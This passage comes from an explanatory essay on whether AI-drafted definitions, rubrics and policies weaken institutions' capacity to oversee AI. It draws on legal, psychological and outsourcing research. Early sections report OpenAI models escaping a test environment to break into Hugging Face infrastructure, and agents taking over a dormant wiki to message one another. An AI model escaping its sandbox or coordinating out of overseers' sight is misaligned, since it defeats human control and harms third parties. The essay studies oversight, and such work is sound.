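# Does letting AI draft definitions, rubrics and policies weaken an institution's ability to oversee AI?

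## What is the worry, and what would count as losing the capacity to oversee AI?

Institutions that oversee artificial intelligence do much of that work in writing. They define risk categories, set scoring criteria, issue guidance and explain their decisions. Language models can now produce all of these texts, and institutions have begun to use them for this. The US Transportation Department has planned to draft regulations with AI, and AI companies have models write criteria for scoring other models. The worry is that people who stop writing such texts will slowly lose the ability to judge them, until the institution can no longer tell good AI output from bad. This could happen even if every AI draft were better than what an official would have written.

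### Defining a "serious AI incident"

Suppose a regulator wants companies to report serious AI incidents, and an official has to write down which events those are.

She could define a serious incident by the harm it causes, as the European Union's AI Act does in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes nearly in full. Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. She could instead define it by conduct, and count any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, whether or not harm follows. The conduct definition is an illustration, not law, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*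 takes a related approach. The company has disclosed unexpected or concerning model behaviour under that framework since September 2026.

The table applies the wordings to five events, two real and three invented. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That spring, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken over a dormant German-language wiki. They left about 18,000 posts in two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that the wiki episode did measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

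| Event | Serious under the harm wording? | Serious under the conduct wording? |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic model, used as intended, misses a tumour and the patient dies | Yes | No |
| A benefits system, working as configured, unlawfully refuses disabled applicants | Yes, as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Arguably | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over the German wiki | Probably not | Yes |
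| An agent tries to leave its test environment and the barrier holds | No | Yes |

Each wording leaves out events that most people would want a regulator to hear about. The difficulty also arises in real cases. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the wiki episode with each part of Article 3(49) and finds that none fits comfortably, although OpenAI sent the European Commission a serious incident report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did make the Hugging Face breach reportable but may not cover future incidents. One complication is that the Act's reporting duty begins when a company places a model on the market, whereas OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a research model it had never released.

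The wording also affects what companies report and how quickly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An event outside these categories has no obvious deadline. Hennis notes that near misses appear nowhere in the Act and three times in the code, where they feed into a company's own risk assessments. A regulator that has only a definition based on harm therefore learns mainly from accidents that have already happened. With one based on conduct, it would also hear about failed escapes, along with many trivial oversteps that someone would have to sort. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the type of incident and the degree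 to which a risk has materialised as separate design choices. An official who asks a language model for "a definition of a serious AI incident" may get a fluent answer in which both choices have already been made.

AI already applies such definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written classifications. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is labelled an "AI Incident", partly on the ground that the agents disrupted "critical online infrastructure". That reason is weak because the wiki was dormant, but a reader needs some idea of what lawyers mean by critical infrastructure to notice the problem. The label may still be defensible, since "incident" is a lower bar than the Act's "serious incident".

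### The basic terms

Conceptual drafting means writing the definitions, categories and criteria that an institution will later apply, such as the definition in the example. It also includes writing rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often with weights, for scoring a piece of work. Policy drafting means writing the rules, guidance and justifications by which an institution acts. In the example, it would cover the deadlines, the reporting form and the explanation that the regulator gives to companies. The two overlap. DLA Piper complains that the Act leaves many of the terms in Article 3(49) vague or undefined, so whoever writes guidance on "serious" or "irreversible" is still partly writing the definition.

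Deliberative competence is the ability of an institution's people to frame a question, weigh reasons and defend a choice among alternatives. For the official, that means coming up with the conduct wording, asking whether reports of failed escapes are worth the staff time, and explaining to a court why the line is drawn where it is. Oversight capacity is broader and consists of the competence, time, information and authority to judge AI output and to reject or change it.

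### Who oversees AI at the end of 2026

Company safety teams do the testing and monitoring closest to the models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine models and incidents using whatever access they can get. Among regulators, the European Commission has some of the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit with these powers when the powers took effect, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38.

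The powers are largely untried. In October the Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use, among other topics. It also reports doubts among lawyers that the Act covers testing at all, because it exempts research. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

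Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed. That was a failure of oversight, but it isn't evidence that AI drafting weakens anyone's judgment. The overseers lacked information, and a few dozen officials can review only a limited amount. The worry would be confirmed only if AI drafting made overseers less competent.

### The argument in five links

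The concern has entered the literature on public administration: Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, lists legal drafting among the opportunities of AI and the deskilling of public servants among its risks. An essay in Social Europe makes the case for institutions in particular. It describes a ministry or regulator as accumulated judgment, which lives in people more than in documents and passes on through apprenticeship. AI matches the output of junior staff most easily, so their posts go first, and those are the posts in which people learn to judge. The essay offers a mechanism but no measurements. The argument has five links:

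1. Drafting is where an institution forms its judgment. The official discovers the problem of the wiki because she has to choose between two sentences.
2. Delegation removes that practice. She now receives a finished sentence and approves it.
3. Competence declines as a result, in her or in those who come after her.
4. Weaker competence means worse judgment of AI output, so flawed drafts get through.
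5. The decline goes unnoticed, because the people who would have to notice it are the people whose judgment has weakened.

Much of the dispute is about the fourth link. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) supports it by arguing that legislatures can delegate decisions to central banks and agencies because they can monitor them, assess their work and take the power back. If an AI system understands the institution far better than the institution understands the system, that monitoring fails. American administrative law suggests a reply. Courts often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, so they check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains. Perhaps officials could oversee AI drafts the same way, without matching the drafter's skill. But the law also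 requires an agency's true reasons, not plausible justifications made up afterwards. When a model has written both the rule and its justification, and the official who signs them never weighed the alternatives, it is hard to say whose reasons they are. Procedural checks reduce the expertise a reviewer needs, but somebody must still have weighed the alternatives.

### Capacity dissolution

Yao (2026) gives the most careful philosophical version of the worry in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*. Yao assumes an AI that carries out every specified task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which purposes should govern. This assumption tests whether learning matters for any reason besides AI's mistakes, since that reason would weaken as models improve. Yao argues that people would still need the capacities to set ends, give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise an arrangement,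 and take part in the shared practices that teach the other four.

Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". More exactly, it is a breakdown in the relation between an output, the people who rely on it, and the practice that lets them answer for it. In one example, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does. This can happen even where specialists keep their skills and there is a formal right of appeal. It is also easy to miss, because institutions have long treated documents as evidence of ability. A policy memo, for example, was taken as evidence that someone understood the alternatives. With AI, the memo is often more polished than before, but it is no longer evidence of that understanding. Each task successfully delegated to AI can then remove another opportunity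 to practise.

The argument is conceptual, and Yao presents the five capacities as a proposal, not a validated scale. The argument also assumes a flawless AI system, which limits its application to oversight, because an overseer's hardest job is to catch a system that errs or misleads. Yao gives a reason to care about competence even if AI drafts are excellent. It is an empirical question whether competence falls and whether flawed drafts then get through.

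### Four losses that look alike

Suppose the model's draft uses only the harm wording, the official approves it, and a year later an agent's failed escape goes unreported. She might have missed the gap for any of four reasons.

She may have checked carelessly. She knows how to test a definition, but the last thirty drafts were fine, so she skimmed this one. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking a machine's output less carefully because it is usually right. The related problem of automation bias means following a machine's advice over better available evidence. She would show this bias if she had a colleague's memo about the wiki on her desk and still went with the draft. In both cases she still has the skill, and more time or a stronger incentive might quickly restore her performance.

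She may have read the draft closely and still missed the gap because she has not written a definition in four years. This is deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of practice. More time with the draft would help little, but practice might bring the skill back.

An official who joined the regulator after it started using AI models may never have learned to test a definition against awkward cases. This is missed learning, which means never acquiring a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Someone in this position has no earlier skill to refresh. The problem can also stay hidden in an institution for years, as long as older colleagues are still there to ask.

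Or she may be skilled and attentive but not understand this policy, because she never worked through the choices behind it. She could not tell a court why the Act says "irreversible", for example. This can happen with the first AI draft, without any decline in her skill or attention. Officials have always administered texts that their predecessors wrote, but it may be new that no predecessor worked through the choices either.

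The third link requires a decline in competence, and only deskilling and missed learning qualify. An experiment in which reviewers overlook a machine's errors during a single session shows complacency or bias, but it doesn't show whether they have lost a skill.

### What would confirm or refute each link

An institution has lost competence if its people, given enough time and information but no AI, find fewer serious flaws in a draft than they or their predecessors used to, or can no longer explain what the alternatives were. It has lost oversight capacity only if those flaws get through in its ordinary work, when staff have their usual tools and colleagues. Staff could get worse at finding flaws unaided while the institution, with good software, catches more than before.

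| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting forms judgment | People who wrote a policy explain and criticise it better than equally able people who only reviewed it | Careful reviewers do as well as writers |
| Delegation removes the practice | Staff spend less time framing questions and comparing options once AI writes first drafts | Staff put the saved time into rival drafts and argument |
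| Competence declines | Unaided performance falls over months or years, compared with similar staff who still draft | Scores hold steady, or a short refresher restores them |
| Weaker competence means worse judgment of AI output | Reviewers whose unaided skill has fallen catch fewer of the flaws that testers plant in drafts (a seeded-error test) | Checklists, procedure or other tools keep the catch rate up |
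| The decline goes unnoticed | Output figures and staff self-ratings stay level while tested competence drops | Courts, journalists, other agencies or the staff themselves raise the alarm in time |

The last link can be tested only if the decline leaves some trace. According to the Social Europe essay, ordinary measures such as throughput and service levels would look healthy throughout, so the test has to use something else. The essay proposes a "dependency index" that tracks the gap between what staff can do with the system and without it. The gap alone could mislead, because it also widens when the software improves and staff skills stay the same, so the score without the system is a better measure of decline.

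No known study has followed an institution's oversight competence through years of AI drafting. The existing evidence covers individual steps in the suspected causal chain and comes from other settings, such as companies that outsourced their engineering, governments that hired consultants, and pilots and doctors who work with automation. Pilots usually learn of a mistake within minutes, while a flaw in a definition may go unnoticed until an unusual event falls outside it. Studies of pilots are therefore a better guide to how people behave around reliable machines than to how fast, or how far, a regulator's judgment would decline.

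## Why would writing a policy matter to the ability to judge it?

The argument starts from the claim that an institution forms its judgment by drafting. If officials instead do their thinking beforehand and the text merely records it, a model could do the recording with little loss. Judges' experience is useful evidence here, because they have to write out reasons for decisions they have already provisionally made and sometimes find that they can't.

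### Opinions that "won't write"

American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify on paper a result that seemed right and find that they can't. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects several such reports. The judges read the briefs, study the record and agree on an outcome, but whoever drafts the opinion can't find an acceptable justification for it. Occasionally the other side wins as a result. More often the outcome stands but the grounds change, which still matters because later courts will rely on those grounds.

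Oldfather explains this with a distinction from the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. In "knowledge telling", a writer puts down what she already knows, much as she would say it aloud. In "knowledge transforming", she moves between what she believes and how to make a reader understand it, and each problem exposes another. In their example, a writer notices that readers won't understand a key term, tries to define it, realises that her own idea of it is unclear, and has to rethink her whole point. The official in the earlier example would go through the same process when trying to define "serious".

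In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) extends the argument to regulators. She argues that officials with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting others write their reasons, because writing and thinking are so closely connected. She writes in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." She found that American regulators have a stronger legal obligation to write out their reasons than judges or legislators do. She also thinks that editing is not enough, because a busy reviewer tends to accept the draft's framing. But she does not expect Cabinet secretaries to write rules themselves, because a rule is the work of the whole agency and it is enough for people inside the agency to write it.

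One benefit of having employees write policies is that they may object. Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that a junior official told to rebut a public comment may develop qualms halfway through. A model instructed to reject every critical comment would probably do so. Critics of American rulemaking reply that agencies commit themselves long before the comments arrive, so human drafters may not be considering the comments either. Models also don't always comply. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, reports that Anthropic's Claude, when told to be candid, generally declines to make legal arguments that are objectively wrong.

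All of this evidence comes from lawyers reflecting on their own profession, which prizes written reasons. Judges remember the rulings they couldn't justify in writing, but they have no way of knowing how many bad rulings they justified easily.

### What experiments on writing have compared

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember words they produce better than words they read. In a typical experiment, one group reads the pair "rapid – fast" while another sees "rapid – f___" and has to supply the second word. Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of this "generation effect" in a 2007 meta-analysis and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, which means the average person who produced the words would outscore about 66% of those who read them. The effect gives some reason to expect that an official will better remember an alternative she thought of herself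 than one she read in a model's memo, but it doesn't show that she will judge either of them better.

Research on "writing to learn" comes closer to measuring understanding. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020) combined 56 experiments in which schoolchildren wrote about science, social studies or mathematics in lessons. The writers scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on tests of the material than pupils who covered the same content with less writing or none. This gain was modest but consistent across the three subjects and from primary to secondary school. However, the children were learning things their teachers already knew, whereas an official who defines a serious incident has no established answer to check against. Neither body of research compares people who wrote a policy with equally able people who carefully reviewed one, which is the comparison needed to test the first link.

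Winston Sieck and Frank Yates studied framing effects, in which people choose differently between identical options depending on how someone presents them. For example, buyers tend to keep extra insurance cover when it comes with the package and they can drop it for a discount, but tend not to add the same cover for a fee. Oldfather reports that in all three of their experiments, people who wrote out their thinking were less susceptible to such effects. The researchers suggested that writing makes people rework the information they were given, which brings out what the frame had hidden. A finished AI draft is also a frame. A definition based on harm makes harm look like the natural subject, and an official who has to write out her own reasons may be more likely to notice that the definition leaves out conduct.

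Writing can also make judgment worse. In two later studies, Sieck and colleagues asked people how similar pairs of stories were. Those who had to justify their answers in writing paid more attention to surface similarities and less to deeper structure, probably because surface features are easier to put into words. Other researchers have found that describing a face aloud makes people worse at recognising it. Oldfather concludes that written justification helps when the important considerations can be put into words and may mislead when they can't. Writing is therefore likely to help a regulator choose a definition, which mostly means stating and comparing considerations. But deciding whether a strange new event resembles the Hugging Face breach is a judgment of analogy, and the official might do better to study the case closely before writing anything.

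Speaking can sometimes provide the same discipline as writing. English judges have traditionally given their reasons aloud and largely without a script, and Oldfather attributes the American reliance on written opinions partly to the country's size. People who talk through a logical puzzle step by step also solve it better than people who work silently. A policy team that actually argues out its choices in a meeting may therefore get much of the benefit of drafting.

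### Writing with a language model

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of writing with AI, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, they remained less engaged. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

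That last finding is the most alarming and has the least support. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the final session, and *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative reading of the results. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, since a person who uses a tool to save effort will presumably make less effort. The recall result is more useful here, because an official who can't remember what her own rule says will struggle to defend it in court.

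A larger group of experiments has tested whether an AI assistant changes what its users think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the attitudes the writers reported afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and the researchers found the same influence on a second topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

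*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a newer paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, repeats the result with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. The questions were weightier and included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most writers didn't realise it. Warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference. Reading the same suggestions as plain text influenced people less than writing with the assistant did. This indirectly supports the first link, since writing seems to shape a person's views more than reading does, even when a machine supplies the words.

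*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 co-writing sessions. People writing with an AI assistant spend much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and less on coming up with ideas. They still feel in full control because they could change anything.

In practice, people change little when they edit an AI draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. A model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, and participants were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.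 In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than they had. Yet more than 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated participants 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when reading the AI versions. Most participants had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how much they edited.

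Most of these participants approved a text that slightly misrepresented them, even though they had already done their own thinking and writing. Writing first therefore does not guarantee careful review. But the participants were writing short opinion pieces and did not have to answer to a court or minister. The studies also measured attitudes and impressions, not whether anyone overlooked a flaw in a rule.

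### Ministers, judges and their ghostwriters

Powerful people have long signed texts that others wrote. Speechwriters write for presidents, lawyers draft ministers' bills, and law clerks draft opinions for American judges. Kroeger's *Ghostwriting Legislation* describes how interest groups, think tanks, companies and bureaucrats help write US state laws. If writing were necessary for judgment, many respected institutions would have lost their ability to judge generations ago. Ascher similarly points out that senior agency officials have always delegated work to fallible subordinates and managed the risk through instructions and attentive review.

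Delegation can mean very different things in practice. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), a defence of judges who delegate, describes a standard arrangement in which the judge tells the clerk how the case should come out, the clerk drafts, and the judge edits. By contrast, a former clerk recalls in *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018) that clerks at the federal trial court in Atlanta would pick up a motion, decide how to resolve it, write the opinion and leave it on the judge's desk. In two years, his judge signed all but two of his draft orders without changing a word. This is one man's recollection, and the drafts may have been good, but it is hard to call that judge the author of the reasoning.

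Oldfather calls it an open question whether editing disciplines thought the way writing does, and suspects that it doesn't. The survival of the courts shows that an institution can delegate heavily and still work, at least where appeals can correct mistakes. It doesn't settle Oldfather's question, because nobody has measured how well the same judges would have decided if they had written more themselves.

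When a clerk drafts a judge's opinions, the clerk gets the practice that the judge gives up, and may later become a lawyer, a professor or a judge. The judge usually spent years writing legal arguments before she had anyone to write them for her. The profession therefore keeps learning to reason on paper even if some of its senior members stop. If a model writes the first draft for the clerk as well, perhaps no one gets that practice.

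Minnesota Lawyer (2026) quotes several judges who already draft rulings with AI but say they still decide the cases themselves. One said he would begin a hypothetical age discrimination case by uploading the file and asking the model to identify statements that appear discriminatory. That request determines which evidence he looks at first, which goes well beyond wording. He may well be right that he remains in charge, but most of the writers whose views shifted in the experiments hadn't noticed any influence either.

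*Dane on law clerks jurisprudential lens* (2020) summarises an essay in which the legal scholar Dane asks why law clerks cause more unease than speechwriters. One plausible answer is that a speech usually presents a position which the president and the cabinet have worked out elsewhere, whereas a judicial opinion contains the reasons for the decision, and nobody may have worked those out anywhere else. In policy work, a press release about a new reporting duty resembles the speech, while the definition and its justification resemble the opinion.

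### What a drafting office leaves to the people who instruct it

The strongest example for defenders of delegation is the UK's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a group of specialist government lawyers who write nearly all government bills. When a department wants a bill, its policy officials and lawyers normally send the office written instructions rather than a draft. The instructions explain in ordinary prose the problem, the current law and what should change.

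For a law on AI incidents, the department would have to decide whether a failed escape counts, whether the developer or the company using the model has the duty to report, when the deadline starts, and what happens to a firm that reports late. Counsel then tries to turn the answers into clauses and writes back wherever they are incomplete or contradictory. If the instructions cover "serious" incidents, counsel will ask whether a near miss can be serious. The department then has to decide, and the exchange may go through several rounds.

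So the minister and her officials can govern without drafting the law themselves, but somebody in the department has written the instructions, a long document full of choices, and defended them against a sceptical reader. The example shows that an institution can hand over the final wording and keep its judgment, but not that it can do without the instructions. Counsel also does more than transcribe, since trying to state a policy as a rule often reveals that the policy is incoherent. The department benefits because counsel returns the problem to it as a question.

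An official could use a language model the same way, by writing full instructions and asking it to list every point they leave open. She could also type one line and get a polished definition that already settles all those points. Both count as "AI drafting", but only the second skips the work that parliamentary counsel require of a department.

### The emperor's secretaries

In Ming China, officials who drafted decisions gained power over them. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to rule directly. One person couldn't handle all the documents arriving from the provinces, so the court created a Grand Secretariat, whose members read each one and attached a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply or write another. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that the slip effectively became the decision, because approving it took a stroke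 of the brush, while rejecting it meant reconstructing the issue and writing an answer. Niu calls this "chancellorization", meaning that formal authority stays at the top while the real capacity to govern moves to those who prepare the papers. Niu expects AI drafting to have the same effect, since a fluent draft is easy to sign and hard to check.

The mechanism is plausible and doesn't require any loss of skill. An emperor who was an excellent judge of policy could still have signed the slips because he lacked the time to do otherwise. In the terms used here, he lost oversight capacity but not necessarily deliberative competence. The Ming secretaries also made the first proposal and the emperor reacted to it, whereas a British department sets out what it wants before counsel writes anything.

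The paper is weak evidence about AI, however. Niu chose the Ming court and two earlier cases because they illustrate the mechanism, and did not look for courts in which secretaries drafted everything and rulers stayed in control. The paper's statistics cover ten democracies from 2016 to 2024 and link more digitised public services to a lower chance that any AI failure appears in a public database. They do not test the mechanism, and Niu accepts that the more digitised countries might simply be safer.

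### Which parts of drafting do the thinking?

Choosing what the policy is about seems to matter most. Once the official has a harm-based definition in front of her, she can spend hours improving it without asking whether the regulator should also hear about conduct. The experiments on framing, Dooling's worry about editing and the story of the Ming slips all point to the same danger, that the person reviewing a proposal works within its terms. Choosing criteria is similar, because trying to define "serious" reveals that nobody has decided what it means. Answering objections is also part of the thinking. That is when a judge finds that she can't justify her intended ruling in writing, or a junior official discovers that the critics have a point.

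An institution can let a model handle formatting, numbering, cross-references and house style with little loss, and also draft texts that apply a settled rule to an easy case. Oldfather thinks that a judge who leaves such opinions to a clerk gives up nothing important, since writing them wouldn't have changed her mind. Checking for consistency is mostly safe to delegate too. Software can find that a rule uses "incident" in two senses, but if it then picks one without telling anyone, it may hide a disagreement that the agency needed to resolve.

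Turning a settled policy into sentences falls somewhere in between. British departments have long left this to specialists, so it can't be essential for policymakers to do it themselves. But changes in wording can change the meaning. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the AI paragraphs made participants sound surer and more extreme than they were. In a rule, a similar shift could turn "may" into "must" or remove a qualification that a company will later rely on. An official who has written the instructions, tried them on the German wiki and answered the likely objections is well placed to spot such a change, but only if she reads the clause more closely than most participants read the paragraphs stating their own opinions.

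## What do firms lose when they stop doing work they still have to judge?

Companies have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A carmaker that stops designing its own brakes still has to decide whether the supplier's brakes are good and suit the car. Management researchers have compared hundreds of such companies, some over twenty years or more, to find out whether companies that hand over a task also lose what they knew about it, and whether they then make worse decisions.

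### Why a company may need to know more than it makes

The best-known statement of this worry is *The Core Competence of the Corporation*, a 1990 article by the management scholars C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel. They argued that a company's lasting strength lies in a few skills that it uses across many products, which they called core competences. Honda, for example, used its skill with engines in cars, motorcycles and lawnmowers. They warned that buying a component can be a quick way to a better product but does little to build skill among the company's own people. One of their examples was Chrysler, which increasingly relied on engines from Mitsubishi and Hyundai. The idea is hard to test, because it's easy to call a skill "core" once a company has succeeded with it.

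Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a more exact account in the same year. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it, and argued that this depends largely on what the firm already knows. A research department therefore produces inventions and also employs people who can understand inventions made elsewhere. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see that a new development matters, and so see no reason to invest again. Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm could simply buy the missing capacity, because much of it consists of knowing the firm's own products and routines. The official from the earlier example depends on the same kind of knowledge. If a model suggests that she also collect reports of near misses, she can use the suggestion only if she knows enough about how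 companies test their models to see why it matters.

In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that companies whose products combine many technologies need to know more than their own production requires. This is partly because the technologies develop at different speeds and a change in one part can affect others in ways nobody predicted. When digital electronics replaced hydromechanical controls, an engine maker that bought its controls still had to work out what the change meant for the rest of the engine. Companies with this broader knowledge could coordinate a loose network of specialist suppliers. Brusoni and colleagues therefore treat outsourcing production and outsourcing knowledge as separate decisions.

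### What happened when companies stopped drafting their own patents

The closest study to the AI question is about patent lawyers. A patent application is partly a definition, since its claims set out what the applicant will own. Whoever drafts it must first search the "prior art", everything already public in the field, to show that the invention is new. An in-house lawyer who does this also learns which rivals are working on similar things. That knowledge is useful later, when a rival wins a patent. Under European rules, the company has nine months to file an opposition, a fairly cheap way to get the patent struck out. To use it, somebody has to notice the patent in time and know the field well enough to find its weak point.

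In *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, Reitzig and Wagner (2010) tested whether companies that had outside law firms draft and file their patent applications became worse at spotting and opposing rivals' patents. They used European Patent Office records from 1980 to 2001 for 504 European companies with at least 100 applications each. For each company and year, they measured the share of applications filed by outside attorneys, which averaged 48%, and the number of oppositions the company brought. The main estimates cover 373 companies because the statistical method drops any company whose number of oppositions never changed, and most of those had never filed one.

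In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected oppositions) = company effect + β × share outsourced + γ × log(applications) + controls

The company effect absorbs lasting differences between companies, so the estimate reflects how each company's oppositions changed as its own outsourcing changed. Reitzig and Wagner estimated β at −0.312, which means a company that moved from drafting everything itself to drafting nothing would file e^(−0.312), or about 0.73, times as many oppositions, a drop of 27%. Given the standard error, the drop is likely between about 18% and 35%. For the average company, which filed fewer than two oppositions a year, a 27% drop is roughly one fewer opposition every two years.

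Outsourced drafting was still linked to fewer oppositions after Reitzig and Wagner controlled for whether companies also hired outsiders to handle their oppositions. Companies that did so filed more oppositions, so that choice doesn't explain the drop. Reitzig and Wagner also controlled for the size of the company's patent portfolio, its spread across technologies, swings in its workload, its industry, the year and nine indicators of the quality of its inventions.

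The outsourced drafts were good. In a companion paper, the same researchers found that the more filing a company outsourced, the larger the share of its applications that became patents. A manager who tracked that share would have seen outsourcing succeed, but not that the company was overlooking more of its rivals' patents. People who worry about AI drafting expect the same pattern, in which the drafts are good and the institution doesn't notice that its oversight is getting weaker.

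The result has several limitations. Reitzig and Wagner counted oppositions filed, not oppositions won. A company that had lost interest in patents might both close its patent department and file fewer oppositions, which would produce the same correlation without any loss of ability. The controls make this less likely, but the researchers accept that they can't rule out more complicated selection effects. The companies were also judging rivals' patents, not drafts from their own attorneys. So the study suggests the loss of a related ability, whereas the question about AI is mainly whether officials can still review the drafts they receive. The loss was also partial, since a company that outsourced all its drafting still filed almost three-quarters as many oppositions.

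How firms lost the knowledge also matters. Reitzig and Wagner point to the dismissal of in-house attorneys, who took years of experience with them. An official who starts using a language model usually keeps her job, at least at first. The patent study is therefore a better guide to an agency that stops hiring drafters than to one whose experienced staff draft less.

### Handing over the task and keeping the knowledge

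Takeishi (2002), in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, asked whether a company can outsource a task without losing what it knows. Japanese carmakers often specify what a part must do and leave the detailed design to a supplier. Nine suppliers described 45 such projects, with each supplier covering about five customers. The suppliers' engineers rated how much the carmaker's engineers knew about the part, on eighteen points, and how good the finished design was. Because each supplier worked for several carmakers, Takeishi could compare customers of the same supplier, which controls for differences in skill between suppliers.

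Carmakers whose engineers knew more got better designs from suppliers. In routine projects, it helped to know how the part fits with the rest of the car, which Takeishi calls architectural knowledge. Detailed knowledge of the part itself made no clear difference, probably because the supplier already had it. But it became more important when a project involved new technology, because neither side had solved the problems before. A sales manager at one supplier described a carmaker that couldn't properly evaluate the supplier's most advanced components and always adopted them later than its leading rivals.

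If officials resemble these engineers, an official reviewing a routine AI-drafted definition mainly needs to know how it works with the deadlines, the fines and the rest of the law, and can leave much of the phrasing to the model. If the definition has to cover a new kind of event, like the takeover of the German wiki, she would also need to understand how AI agents behave. AI regulators deal with new kinds of events constantly, so they can rely on the model less often than a carmaker buying a familiar part can rely on its supplier.

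The sample is small, and the suppliers chose which projects to report. They also provided both sets of ratings, so an engineer who was pleased with a project may have rated the customer's staff more highly. Still, Takeishi has other evidence that keeping the knowledge is difficult. In a later survey of suppliers, carmakers that had handed over more of a part's design tended to know less about the part. They even tended to know less about how it fitted the car, although that was still their job.

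An engineer at one carmaker recalled that after suppliers took over designing a component, the designs were very good for the first few years, but the company's own engineers then forgot what they had known about it and quality stopped improving as expected. *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?* (Novak and Stern, 2007) found a similar pattern in luxury cars. Outsourcing was associated with better initial performance, and doing more in-house with greater improvement afterwards. An agency that tests AI drafting for six months could easily see an early gain and stop measuring before any decline began.

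### When outsourcing does less harm

Many banks bought internet technology from outside firms when they adopted it, which provides some evidence on who can outsource safely. In *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, Weigelt (2009) distinguished having access to a technology from being able to combine it with existing business processes and build on it. Using survey and archival data, she found that banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse in the market. The harm was smaller at banks with experience in related earlier technology.

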